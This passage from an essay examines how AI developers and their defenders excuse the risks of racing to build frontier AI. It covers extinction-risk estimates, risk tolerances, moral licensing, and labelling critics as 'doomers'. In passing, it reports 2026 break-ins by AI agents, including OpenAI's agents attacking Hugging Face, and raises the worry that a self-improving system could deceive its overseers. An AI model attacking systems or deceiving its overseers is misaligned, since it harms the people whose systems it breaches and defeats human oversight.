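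This matters for the argument that existing law is enough. Boston 25 News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* reports Mark Zuckerberg of Meta saying that companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm, and TimesLIVE's *Tech leaders and governments split over ‘AI doom’ fears* (2026) quotes Huang's similar advice to apply existing liability laws first. Liability works well when a survivor can prove who caused the harm and the company can afford to pay. Once the damage exceeds everything the company owns, further damage costs it nothing more, and nobody can sue if everyone is dead.

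### Whether imposing a risk is an injury

Until a catastrophe happens, a developer can claim to have put people at risk without injuring them. Philosophers disagree about whether a risk is itself a harm. The legal philosopher Stephen Perry argues that it is not. On this view, if a speeding driver narrowly misses a child who never notices the car, the child is no worse off than before. John Oberdiek, another legal philosopher, argues that imposing a risk on people can limit their freedom by taking away safe options, even if they are never hurt. For example, someone who sets a trap on a footpath takes away a safe route, even from a walker who happens to step around the trap.

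Oberdiek's argument seems particularly strong for AI because nobody can move away from a danger to the whole world, whereas a walker who learns about a trap can choose another path.

Even if Perry is right, the developer may still be at fault, because an act can be wrong without harming anyone. Drunk driving is illegal whether or not the driver hits somebody. If the norm is against exposing others to grave risk without their consent, a developer does not show that he follows it by saying that nobody has been hurt.

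### What a 1% risk amounts to

If AI had a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected number of deaths would be 80 million. This is an average over possible outcomes, since in this example either everyone dies or nobody does. Each person would face a 1 in 100 chance of being killed.

Regulators have had to decide how much risk a company may impose on the public. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) divides risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. It first used this scheme for nuclear power stations, then consulted the public about extending it. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* reports that the scheme was accepted as "universally applicable". For a member of the public, a risk becomes unacceptable when the chance of death exceeds 1 in 10,000 per year. Even below that limit, companies must reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable.

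The limit is annual, whereas people usually give the chance of an AI catastrophe as a total. A total risk of 1% spread evenly over a century would be about 1 in 10,000 a year, which is the limit. The same 1% spread over ten years would be about ten times the limit each year, and 10% over ten years would be about 105 times the limit. People can easily lose track of the period. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of extinction at more than 10% "within the next decade", but then describes that figure as the chance by 2030, which would more than double the risk per year.

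Even a reassuring forecast may not meet the standard. The AI forecasters that Harford describes put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people by 2030 at less than 0.5%. If the chance were just under 0.5%, each person's risk would be about 1 in 1,600 over some four years, or 1 in 6,400 a year. The forecasters may have meant something far lower, but "less than 0.5%" does not by itself show that the risk is within HSE's limit.

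HSE wrote its limit for industrial hazards that engineers can study, whereas the AI figures are mostly guesses. But HSE's scheme covers risks "whether or not they are quantifiable", according to *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, a paper on HSE's methods. The paper also calls the risk of harm "an inescapable aspect of life" and says that people must balance safety against the benefits they would give up for it.

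The developer's strongest answer is AI's benefits, but these justify building AI much more easily than they justify hurrying. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, it would save 80 million lives in a little over 13 years. That figure compares building AI with never building it. A one-year delay would mean 6 million more deaths, so on the same assumptions the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points.

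### Leaders who state the odds

Many people who build AI do not deny the danger. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", according to TimesLIVE. Amodei told CBS in September 2026 that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks, and CBS News used the remark in the headline of *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes videos by the nonprofit Palisade Research in which current and former staff of the leading laboratories discuss human extinction. By contrast, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that Huang told CBS the chance of the world ending in 2030 was zero.

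| Who | Stated chance | Of what | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Human extinction | Smartmania |
| Dario Amodei | 10% to 25% | A catastrophic outcome | Scribner |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | "Doom", which can mean extinction or something less | Scribner |
| Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks | 10% to 20% | The collapse of society | Scribner |
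| Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic | More than 10% | AI killing all humans within ten years | Harford |
| Jensen Huang | 0% | The end of the world in 2030 | Hong |

These figures concern different events and periods, so they may disagree less, or more, than they appear to. Hinton calls such estimates a "wild guess". An AI Impacts survey of AI researchers also combined different events, because its question covered both human extinction and permanent, severe disempowerment, which people might survive. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports that Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, cited the median answer as a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". Smartmania reports that only about a tenth of the researchers contacted took part.

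Someone who gives a 20% chance of catastrophe is not denying injury, however rough the estimate. If they are neutralizing anything, they are more likely to be using necessity, the replacement claim or higher loyalties.

A leader who warns about AI might still deny the injury one model at a time. Leaders usually state the danger for the whole industry over many years, but they decide whether to release a single model this month. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of AI risk from "very low" to "low", according to NDTV's *What Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk Have Said About AI*. If that rating concerns the company's current models, it is consistent with Amodei's much higher estimate for the future. But a company could rate every model as low risk until it built one that caused a catastrophe. To avoid this, it would need to decide in advance how much total risk it will accept,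 and count each model's risk toward that total.

The technique seems to be a better fit for people who dismiss the danger. Donald Trump called concerns about AI risk a "hoax" in a September phone call with Huang, according to BOL News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang pushes back on AI doomsday claims*. But someone who sincerely sees no danger may have nothing to neutralize, so a critic would have to show that the person accepts a norm against endangering people and that their disbelief protects them from blame for violating it.

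Huang meets the first condition, since he told CBS that the industry should not go faster than it should and that compromising safety "can't happen", according to Hong. There is some evidence that he meets the second, because he rejects a 10% estimate as unscientific but has no better science for his own estimate of 0%. He also sells chips that would go unsold in a slowdown. Still, the forecasters' figure for 2030 is closer to his than to Hubinger's, so he may simply have rounded a small number down to zero.

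### Whether talk of catastrophe hides present harm

Some critics think developers who warn of extinction are denying a different injury. The linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that AI companies direct attention to a future disaster, "never mind the environmental destruction and the labour exploitation" (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026). Tech leaders reply that they are only warning people about what is coming and that safety is a priority now and later (Information for Practice, *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*).

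If Bender is right, the warnings can themselves serve as a neutralization. Exploited workers are identifiable people who have already been injured, so a company would find their injuries harder to deny. It might find it easier to change the subject to a danger so large that everything else looks minor.

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, also thinks the fear of an AI takeover is overblown and worries more about a few companies controlling the information people receive. Harford is concerned that AI is drawing attention away from nuclear war and pandemics. None of them shows that people who hear about extinction care less about other harms, and some people may care more about all of them. It would be better to judge companies by what they disclose. If a company publishes its estimate of extinction risk but not its electricity use or what it pays the people who label its data, that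 gives Bender's accusation some support.

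## Safety work as moral credit and as a reason to join a racing lab

A developer can also admit that his work is dangerous and point to the good he does elsewhere. The criminologist Carl Klockars heard this defense from a dealer in stolen goods, whom he called Vincent Swaggi in *The Professional Fence* (1974). Swaggi admitted he had done some bad things but thought the good in his life outweighed them. Klockars called this reasoning the metaphor of the ledger.

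Someone who denies injury says he has nothing to make up for. Swaggi, a fence, admitted that he had something to make up for and claimed he had done so, but his generosity to his neighbors didn't compensate the owners of the stolen goods.

Frontier developers can count their safety research as moral credit. Whether it makes up for the risks of racing depends on what the research achieves. A separate psychological question is whether doing good in one area makes people more careless in another.

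### Whether good deeds license bad ones

Psychologists call this effect moral licensing. *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001) reported three early experiments on it. In one, some participants first had the opportunity to reject openly sexist claims. Afterwards they were readier than others to prefer a man for a job that people associate with men.

A good deed may make people feel freer to do a bad one in two ways. It may offset the bad deed in their minds, or it may work as a credential that changes how they see the later act. *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* (Kuper and Bott, 2019) gives the example of a personnel manager who has just objected to racist statements. He may then prefer a white applicant to an equally qualified black one and still think of himself as unprejudiced. Credentials seem the greater danger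 for an AI company, because managers who are sure of their own caution may not notice that a decision is reckless.

The evidence for moral licensing looked good at first. In 2015, Blanken and colleagues combined 91 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.31, or about a third of a standard deviation. A typical person who had first done something good then behaved worse than about 62% of the comparison group.

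The true effect is probably smaller. Journals prefer positive results, so a small study is more likely to be published if it happened to find a large effect. Kuper and Bott checked for this bias in 76 results, which had an average effect of 0.27 before correction. One method uses the relationship between studies' precision and their results to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. It gave −0.05, essentially no effect. Another method estimates how often studies without a significant result go unpublished, and it gave 0.18. Kuper and Bott thought the first figure might be too low and the second too high.

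Large replications also found little or no effect. Kuper and Bott cite two sets of studies, with 801 and 1,274 participants, that found no effect, and one with 3,134 participants that found an effect of 0.15. In FORRT's catalog of replications, *Moral credentials and the expression of prejudice* lists a 2024 attempt to repeat Monin and Miller's work as a failure.

Rotella, Jung and colleagues, in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, offer an explanation for the mixed results. They sorted 115 experiments by whether anybody was watching the participants. After correcting for publication bias, they found a licensing effect of 0.51 when someone was watching and −0.01 when nobody was. People may therefore use good deeds mainly to protect their reputation, and hardly at all to quiet their conscience. This explanation is promising but unproven, because the experiments may also have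 differed in other ways.

If Rotella and colleagues are right, moral licensing is poor support for the idea that an engineer privately consoles himself with his employer's safety research. It better fits a company whose public reputation for caution is strong enough that it can risk some of it. People may build such a reputation on purpose. *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials* (2012) reports experiments in which participants who expected to do something that could look racist first tried to earn moral credentials. A critic could suspect the same of a company that announces a safety program shortly before a risky release, but a company worried about the release would also do this.

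A company's good works can also affect how its staff behave. The economists John List and Fatemeh Momeni hired more than 1,500 people to test this for *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*. The workers transcribed images and, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, received part of their wages in advance, so they could keep the money without doing the work or falsely report that an image was unreadable. When List and Momeni introduced corporate social responsibility, 24% more of the workers shirked. This is some evidence that an employer's good deeds can make its staff feel licensed to behave badly, but shirking on a small online job is very different from taking risks with other people's lives.

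The cost of the good deed may also matter. Donnelly (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, cites a 2012 study in which good deeds that cost nothing led to licensing, while costly ones led people to keep behaving well. She adds that researchers have a poor understanding of when each happens. If the finding holds for companies, critics should worry more about a safety announcement than about an expensive delay.

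The psychological evidence is too weak to show that safety work makes AI companies reckless. Critics of the idea that good deeds offset bad ones have a better argument, about what safety work can and cannot make up for.

### Lowering a risk and offsetting it

Mitigation lowers the risk of the act in question, as when a company improves the safeguards on its own model or delays a release until it has fixed a fault. Moral credit leaves that risk unchanged and weighs some other good against it.

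Suppose that a company's models, even with all their safeguards, add three percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, and that the safety research it shares lowers the risk from other companies' models by one point. The company then raises the overall risk by two points, however much the research cost. If better safeguards cut the risk from its own models from three points to one, its net effect on the risk would be zero.

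Shared safety research is still a better credit than Swaggi's. An AI catastrophe would threaten everyone, so a company that makes a rival's model safer protects the same people its own model endangers. If its research removed four points of risk while its models added three, the company would make the world safer overall, and it would have a sound argument for its work and not need an excuse. A company that offers something else, such as new medicines, has to argue that the people it endangers should accept the risk in exchange for that benefit.

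But not all of the research counts in favor of racing, because some of it could be done without a frontier model. Suppose outside researchers, or a company that had stopped building more capable models, could have achieved 0.6 of the one-point reduction in risk. Without the race, the risk would have been 0.6 points lower than if the company did nothing, and with the race it is two points higher. Racing therefore adds 2.6 points of risk. To justify it, the company has to show what it learned from its most capable models that nobody could have learned otherwise.

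Some safety research also makes AI more capable. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a career guide that the nonprofit substantially updated in August 2024, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce answers they would rate more highly. Many researchers consider this an alignment technique, but it has arguably sped up the whole field, because a model that does what people want is more useful. A company that claims moral credit for such research should also count the acceleration against itself.

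### What became of OpenAI's pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to use a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to work on controlling AI much smarter than people. It set up a team called Superalignment to do this. The pledge was better than most because it named an amount that people could check. It was also smaller than it sounded, because it excluded any computing power OpenAI secured later. If the company's total grew tenfold, the same amount would be 2% of it.

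In spring 2024, several senior members of the team left. According to 80,000 Hours, they complained of a lack of support, and OpenAI had reportedly not given them the computing power it had promised. OpenAI then dissolved the team. Jan Leike, who had led it with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he resigned that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

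When Superalignment ended, OpenAI said its other research teams would continue the work. But the company had received credit for pledging computers to the team on the day it announced the pledge, while the team had to wait for them. A pledge should therefore count as a good deed only once the company has kept it.

Even if every company published its safety spending and staffing, the figures would not establish how much its safety work achieves, because companies decide for themselves what to call safety. The label can cover both testing whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon and training a chatbot to be polite.

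In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) analyzed how three chatbot developers used the word "safety" in 75 public documents. They found that the companies spread responsibility among themselves, users and governments while leaving it unclear who was accountable. The researchers argue that this language makes the companies look like legitimate guardians of the technology. They did not test the companies' products, so a company that writes this way could still have good safeguards.

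Independent ratings are more useful, but they mostly compare companies with one another, and a company can have the best grade in the industry and still add more risk than it removes. 80,000 Hours reported in 2024 that the AI Lab Watch project ranked Anthropic first on avoiding extreme risks, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with Meta and Microsoft far behind. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, graded developers twice in 2025. The best overall grade both times was a C+, and no company got more than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. All these ratings predate the 2026 break-ins by AI agents.

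*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, the company with the best reputation for safety. Hubinger believes the company is trying its best, but wrote that it still has no plan for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to have one. He has good reason to value his own team's work, so his doubts deserve weight. The work may still make today's models safer, and may yet lead to a plan. But Anthropic cannot count a solution it does not have as moral credit against the risk of building superintelligence.

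### The argument for joining

An employee can also keep a moral ledger, counting good deeds against harmful ones. An engineer who makes models more powerful may feel better about it because he gives away part of his salary or because his colleagues work on safety, but neither makes his own work less dangerous. A colleague whose job is to find and fix dangerous faults doesn't need this ledger, provided the job actually lowers the risk.

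80,000 Hours thinks that safety and security jobs at frontier AI companies can be among the best ways to prevent a catastrophe, for several reasons. A safety researcher at one of these companies may have stronger models, more computing power and better collaborators than elsewhere. Someone who designs its safety policies can talk to the people who will have to follow them. Staff who protect a model from theft reduce a danger even if the company as a whole is making things worse.

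Insiders may also influence the company's decisions by raising objections, organizing complaints or resigning. 80,000 Hours expects that this often makes no difference and can backfire, so it advises people to treat influence as a bonus, not a main reason to take a job.

Its advice depends heavily on the job. As a rule of thumb, it tells people to avoid work that mainly speeds up progress toward AI that could transform the world. In its view, training ever larger models probably speeds up that progress most. It also advises against sales, fundraising, communications and most other roles, unless people trust the company's leaders enough to want the company to succeed.

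Applicants often add that if they turned the job down, someone else would do the same work. 80,000 Hours finds this argument weak. A company that chooses one applicant over the others probably expects that person to do the work better, and its high salaries suggest that it is short of talent. This is a reason to refuse harmful work, such as training larger models, because a company that has to hire its second choice will do a little less harm. It is also a reason to accept safety work, such as testing models for dangerous abilities.

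The guide discloses a possible conflict of interest in a note. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of its largest funder, is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic. Still, the guide advises against most jobs at these companies and sums up its recommendation as "it's complicated".

### The objections

The most basic objection is that a single employee can change very little. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no company has a workable way to align AI smarter than people, and that one more researcher would not substantially improve the odds. Companies devote most of their resources to making models more capable. The post adds that a contract might prevent a researcher from taking any important alignment discovery elsewhere.

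The objection about small odds is weaker than it seems. Parfit's argument about tiny chances implies that even a small improvement is worth a career if the stakes are as high as the post assumes. The objection is stronger if the researcher also does harm, for instance by making the company look safer than it is. Respected safety researchers help a company recruit and may reassure politicians who would otherwise regulate it. Each researcher who joins also reduces the number of independent critics.

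A new employee's views may also change. 80,000 Hours warns that people who think a company takes the risks too lightly may come to do the same, partly because of the people around them. Companies choose staff who believe in the company's work, so a colleague's honest account can still be biased. Pay adds to the problem because many packages reward people for staying, and some employees stay longer than they think they should.

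Some of these changes of mind may be improvements, since people inside a company know things that outsiders do not. But an employee who changed his mind for good reasons and one who merely adapted to the company will both feel that they have learned something.

Until May 2024, OpenAI also used financial incentives to get departing employees to promise not to criticize it or reveal that they had made the promise. 80,000 Hours reports that a public outcry ended the practice. While it lasted, anyone who planned to work inside the company and warn the public later might have had to give up money to speak out.

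### When staff have changed a decision

Employees do sometimes get their way. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew it. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* reports that OpenAI staff raised concerns publicly and privately about the company's political activities, and that OpenAI responded with clarifications and commitments.

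In the greatest display of staff power at an AI company, employees opposed the body that was supposed to be able to restrain it. In autumn 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired Altman for allegedly being dishonest. Employees threatened to leave, Altman resumed control, and board members lost their seats. Staff can evidently force a frontier company to reverse its most important decision within days.

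In each case, employees succeeded by acting together or by making the dispute public. They won concessions on a contract, political activity and the choice of a chief executive, but none of these stopped a company from training a more capable model. A person who joins a lab hoping to prevent a dangerous training run is therefore relying on influence that has few precedents, and would probably need many colleagues to agree.

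### Leaving

Researchers who leave one AI company often join another. Leike went from OpenAI to Anthropic, which other former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021. Jacob Coxon made the same move in 2026. According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, he chose Anthropic for its reputation for safety and found its efforts sincere. He still resigned in September 2026 and left the industry.

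Coxon wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* reports that he told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. He feared what it would do as the pressure grew, since people who have to race "have to cut corners". He also thought people used an excessive fear of OpenAI and China to justify going faster. In Stanciuc's account, he said researchers see the hazards clearly but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop.

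This account is close to what Sykes and Matza's theory would predict. It comes from someone who worked among these researchers, but it is still one man's description of his colleagues. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with his post. Hubinger wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and kept his job.

Hubinger's decision to stay isn't necessarily a neutralization. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage that gives a model its basic knowledge and abilities, while Hubinger works on alignment. Under 80,000 Hours' rule, people should avoid jobs like Coxon's, but jobs like Hubinger's may be worth taking. The two could agree completely about the danger and both be right about their own careers.

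Coxon left after four months, two months before he would have received any shares, so it is hard to dismiss his warning as an attempt to raise Anthropic's value. His forecast may still be wrong, as may his view that nobody can build such systems responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

Coxon's resignation drew wide attention. Fortune puts the audience for his posts at more than 100 million overnight, and Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with his concerns when announcing a bill to pause AI development. Few employees who quit will get as much attention. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports that Coxon also urged researchers at the companies to "call for different conditions", which they can do without resigning.

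### Grounds for leaving, written in advance

80,000 Hours advises employees to be ready to quit and to keep asking themselves whether they could. But someone whose views have slowly shifted will answer that question with his new views. He can guard against this by writing down, before he starts, what would make him leave. The grounds should be events that a friend outside the company could recognize, because "if the company becomes irresponsible" leaves everything to the judgment he is worried about losing. For example:

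- The company moves me from reducing risks to making models more capable.
- A year from now, my team still has not received the staff or computing power that the company promised it.
- The company releases a model over the written objections of its own safety staff, and does not answer them.
- It drops a safety commitment because of competitors, without saying how close they are.
- It asks me to sign an agreement that would stop me from warning the public about a danger.
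- It starts training a system that improves itself, and nobody can explain how we would notice if it were deceiving us.

The second item would have applied to members of the Superalignment team by the summer of 2024. The last item resembles a question Coxon asked other researchers about whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence "without a rigorous understanding of its mind".

An employee should also write down what he hopes to achieve by joining, and by when. If he joined to influence decisions and cannot name one that he has influenced after two years, his reason for being there has failed, even if the company has done nothing on the list. A safety researcher can check, for example, whether the company has used any of his findings to change a model before release.

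None of this binds him. When one of the events happens, he can decide that this case is different, and sometimes he will be right, since he could not foresee everything when he wrote the list. But he should have to explain the exception to the friend who holds a copy. He will also need savings, and he should know when his shares vest so that he can tell whether he is staying for the work or for the shares.

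## Attacking the critics: “doomer”, “decel” and “Luddite”

Donald Trump responded to Jacob Coxon's warning within days. On September 13, 2026, at his golf course in Doonbeg, Ireland, reporters asked him whether the AI industry should slow down or face more regulation. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says ‘very negative forces’ raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026), he answered that "very negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". He called the people raising the danger negative but did not explain why what they warned of would not happen.

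Sykes and Matza would call this condemning the condemners. A delinquent who dismisses his critics as hypocrites or "deviants in disguise" has, in their phrase, "changed the subject of the conversation". The accusation may be true, but Sykes and Matza were interested in how thinking about other people's wrongdoing, such as police corruption, makes it easier for him to forget his own.

They also noticed that delinquents are quick to spot hypocrisy. A critic who profits from AI is therefore easier to dismiss than one like Coxon, who gave up his shares.

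### Where the labels came from

In the 2000s, people on internet forums used "doomer" for someone who expected oil shortages to bring down industrial civilization. Around 2018, it also became the name of a cartoon of a despairing young man. Investors, officials and engineers now use it for people who think AI could cause a catastrophe. Because the word describes a mood, it suggests the fear comes from the critic's temperament rather than from evidence. It also blurs large differences of opinion, since it covers both people who are certain that AI will kill everyone and people who put the chance at 10%.

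"Decel" is short for "decelerationist". It spread with effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that began in 2022 and wants technology to advance as fast as possible. Its followers use the word for anyone who wants to slow AI down. Those people do want deceleration, but the label also implies that they oppose progress in general. Many of them are enthusiastic about AI's benefits and think a disaster would prevent those benefits.

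"Luddite" implies that the critic is ignorant of technology or afraid of it. The original Luddites were English textile workers who began breaking stocking frames, a kind of knitting machine, in Nottinghamshire in 1811, in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, and the government sent in troops. Many Luddites were skilled workers who used machines themselves, and the stocking frame had been around for more than two centuries. They objected to employers who used machines and untrained labor to make shoddy goods and cut wages.

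Trump has made the same insinuation without using the word. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* reports that he called opponents of data centers "backwards and poor" in August 2026.

### Andreessen's essays of 2023

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI, published *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023. Shin (2023) reports in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), he thought that Luddites appear with every new technology and a "moral panic" follows.

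Andreessen divided the people behind the panic into Baptists and bootleggers. The economist Bruce Yandle coined the phrase for two groups that gained from bans on selling alcohol: Baptists, who supported the bans on principle, and bootleggers, who made money from them. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and the bootleggers exploit their fear, so neither group includes critics who are calm, honest and right.

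Andreessen (2023) also argued that AI will not come to life and decide to kill people, because people own and control it as they do any other technology. This argument is testable, and the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 count against its claim that people control AI.

In October 2023 he followed it with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which argues that slowing AI down will cause deaths and calls preventing AI that would have saved people a form of murder. This casts critics as the wrongdoers. But a delay really could cause deaths, and critics have to answer that point even though Andreessen put it insultingly.

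### Sacks and regulatory capture

David Sacks, another venture capitalist, has attacked the motives of AI's critics for longer than any other American official. He was the White House "AI czar" and now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026), a Freedom Bunker article that takes his side, quotes him from a May 2025 podcast. He accepted that job losses and a superintelligence beyond human control were "legitimate things to worry about", but said Anthropic was exaggerating them and suspected "an agenda".

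In August 2025 Sacks combined a label with a real argument. His post, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), begins "The Doomer narratives were wrong." He was disputing the prediction that one model would improve itself and leave the others far behind. Instead, he wrote, five American companies kept overtaking one another. The argument would be just as good without the word "doomer", and later events could test it. In September 2026 Sacks wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had a "duopoly" at the frontier, and that both companies claimed self-improving AI was widening their lead, though he could not see inside their labs. He had allowed in 2025 that the situation might change, and by his own account five close competitors had become two leaders.

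Sacks made his best-known accusation on October 14, 2025, after Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, shared an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests. He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

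A month later, Sacks turned to the critics' funding, claiming that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had used "propaganda money" to turn Americans against AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced more than $1 billion for work on AI's existential risks to a few donors, including Dustin Moskovitz of Facebook and Jaan Tallinn of Skype. Many of the donors belong to the effective altruism movement. Weiss-Blatt calls the result of this funding a top-down movement, but Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, finds it "more fragmented and less sinister".

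On September 13, 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slower pace, Sacks told him and Sam Altman to "go ahead" in a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). Sacks wrote that their companies could slow down without anyone's permission, and should stop pretending their motives were "purely altruistic", because a damaging cyberattack could expose them to huge liability. If they did not slow down, he added, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

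Much of this post answers the necessity claim well, because Sacks points out, as the companies' critics do, that the companies have a choice. But his test of their sincerity is unfair, because a company can honestly want rules that bind everyone and still be unwilling to stop alone. OpenAI also partly met the test within two weeks, when it paused training of its most capable models after another incident.

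### From critic to traitor

Trump's posts on September 14 were harsher. In one, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX". In another, he claimed that the people spreading it worked for others who did not wish the United States well. RedState's *Trump* (2026) reprints both. In a third post, which RedState covered in a separate article, he wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI that pleased only China, and warned "Traitors, and Leakers" to beware.

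The race claim makes this kind of attack possible. If the country must beat China, anyone who argues for slowing down can seem to be helping China, whatever their reasons. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks made a milder version of this connection in January 2026, when he warned that pessimism about AI could make America lose the race. Unfounded pessimism could indeed slow the country down for nothing, but he would first have to show that it is unfounded.

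News reports sometimes changed what Trump had said. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), in China's *Global Times*, states that Trump's solution was to "put guardrails" in place. In Ireland he said, "We could put guardrails. We can do this and that. But ...", and then complained about the negative forces.

Trump and Sacks do not fit neutralization theory very well, because neither builds frontier AI or accepts that it is as dangerous as its developers say. Their attacks are closer to ordinary political abuse, though a worried developer could borrow them. Amodei, whom Sacks treats as an alarmist, warned against "doomerism" himself in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He partly meant a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk, and he went on to discuss the risks at length, so he was not using the word to avoid the subject. He would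 have been deflecting if he had called a critic of Anthropic a doomer without answering the criticism.

### When a critic's motive matters

A critic's motive matters when he asks people to take his word for something. "I don't see what you see in the lab," Sacks told Amodei and Altman, and hardly anyone else does either. When they describe the dangers of a model they have not released, the public relies on their word and can reasonably ask what they stand to gain.

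This also applies to the organizations that check the companies. Sacks wrote that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". If he is right, METR should disclose the connections, and an evaluator that has none should repeat its most important tests. Moskovitz and Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic, and readers should know that when a group they fund recommends a policy Anthropic favors.

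Critics' motives are irrelevant to an argument whose premises anyone can check. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face regardless of whether a billionaire paid for the report on the attack. Adelstein told Fortune that the fact that some wealthy people consider AI a serious risk "isn't an argument against it". Money can explain why people hear an argument often, but they have to examine the argument itself to judge whether it is sound.

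Interests can also make testimony more credible, when a person says something that costs him money. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". If the regulation would do that, their support for it is a reason to believe they are worried. Sacks holds that regulation would protect these companies from competition, in which case their support for it would prove little. The two men make opposite claims about how regulation would affect the companies, but both conclude that the warnings should be ignored.

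The regulatory capture charge combines a claim about a rule's effects with a claim about why a company supports it. The effects matter more. In August 2026, Sacks called a proposed body that would test models before release a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licenses, and predicted that models would wait in a long queue. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. The proposal needs changing if Sacks is right about the queue and may be a good idea if he is wrong, whatever Amodei's motives for supporting it.

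People can check whether a rule favors big companies by reading it. California's SB 53, an AI safety law that Anthropic endorsed in 2025, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This is some evidence against the claim that Anthropic wanted to burden startups, but it doesn't show what the company would gain from federal testing.

### The same charge from other directions

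Kaptein and van Helvoort quote a remark that excuses are "universally condemned while being universally used". The same is true of attacks on motive, and people on every side of the AI debate make them.

*Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, said on September 18, 2026, that it had investigated the American calls for a slowdown and found an "ulterior motive" of maintaining market dominance. Its article *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026) points out that Amodei's essay appeared the day after news that Anthropic planned to raise $100 billion by selling shares to the public. It also lists the company's purchases of computing power, including a commitment of more than $100 billion to Amazon over ten years.

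These facts bear on whether Anthropic means what it says, but they do not show that its warnings are false. The newspaper also has an interest of its own, because Amodei's plan would restrict China's access to advanced chips. It cited Sacks in support, although he wants America to beat China. It quoted him as calling the proposal "a regulatory capture", but he had written that this would be the conclusion if the companies failed to slow down.

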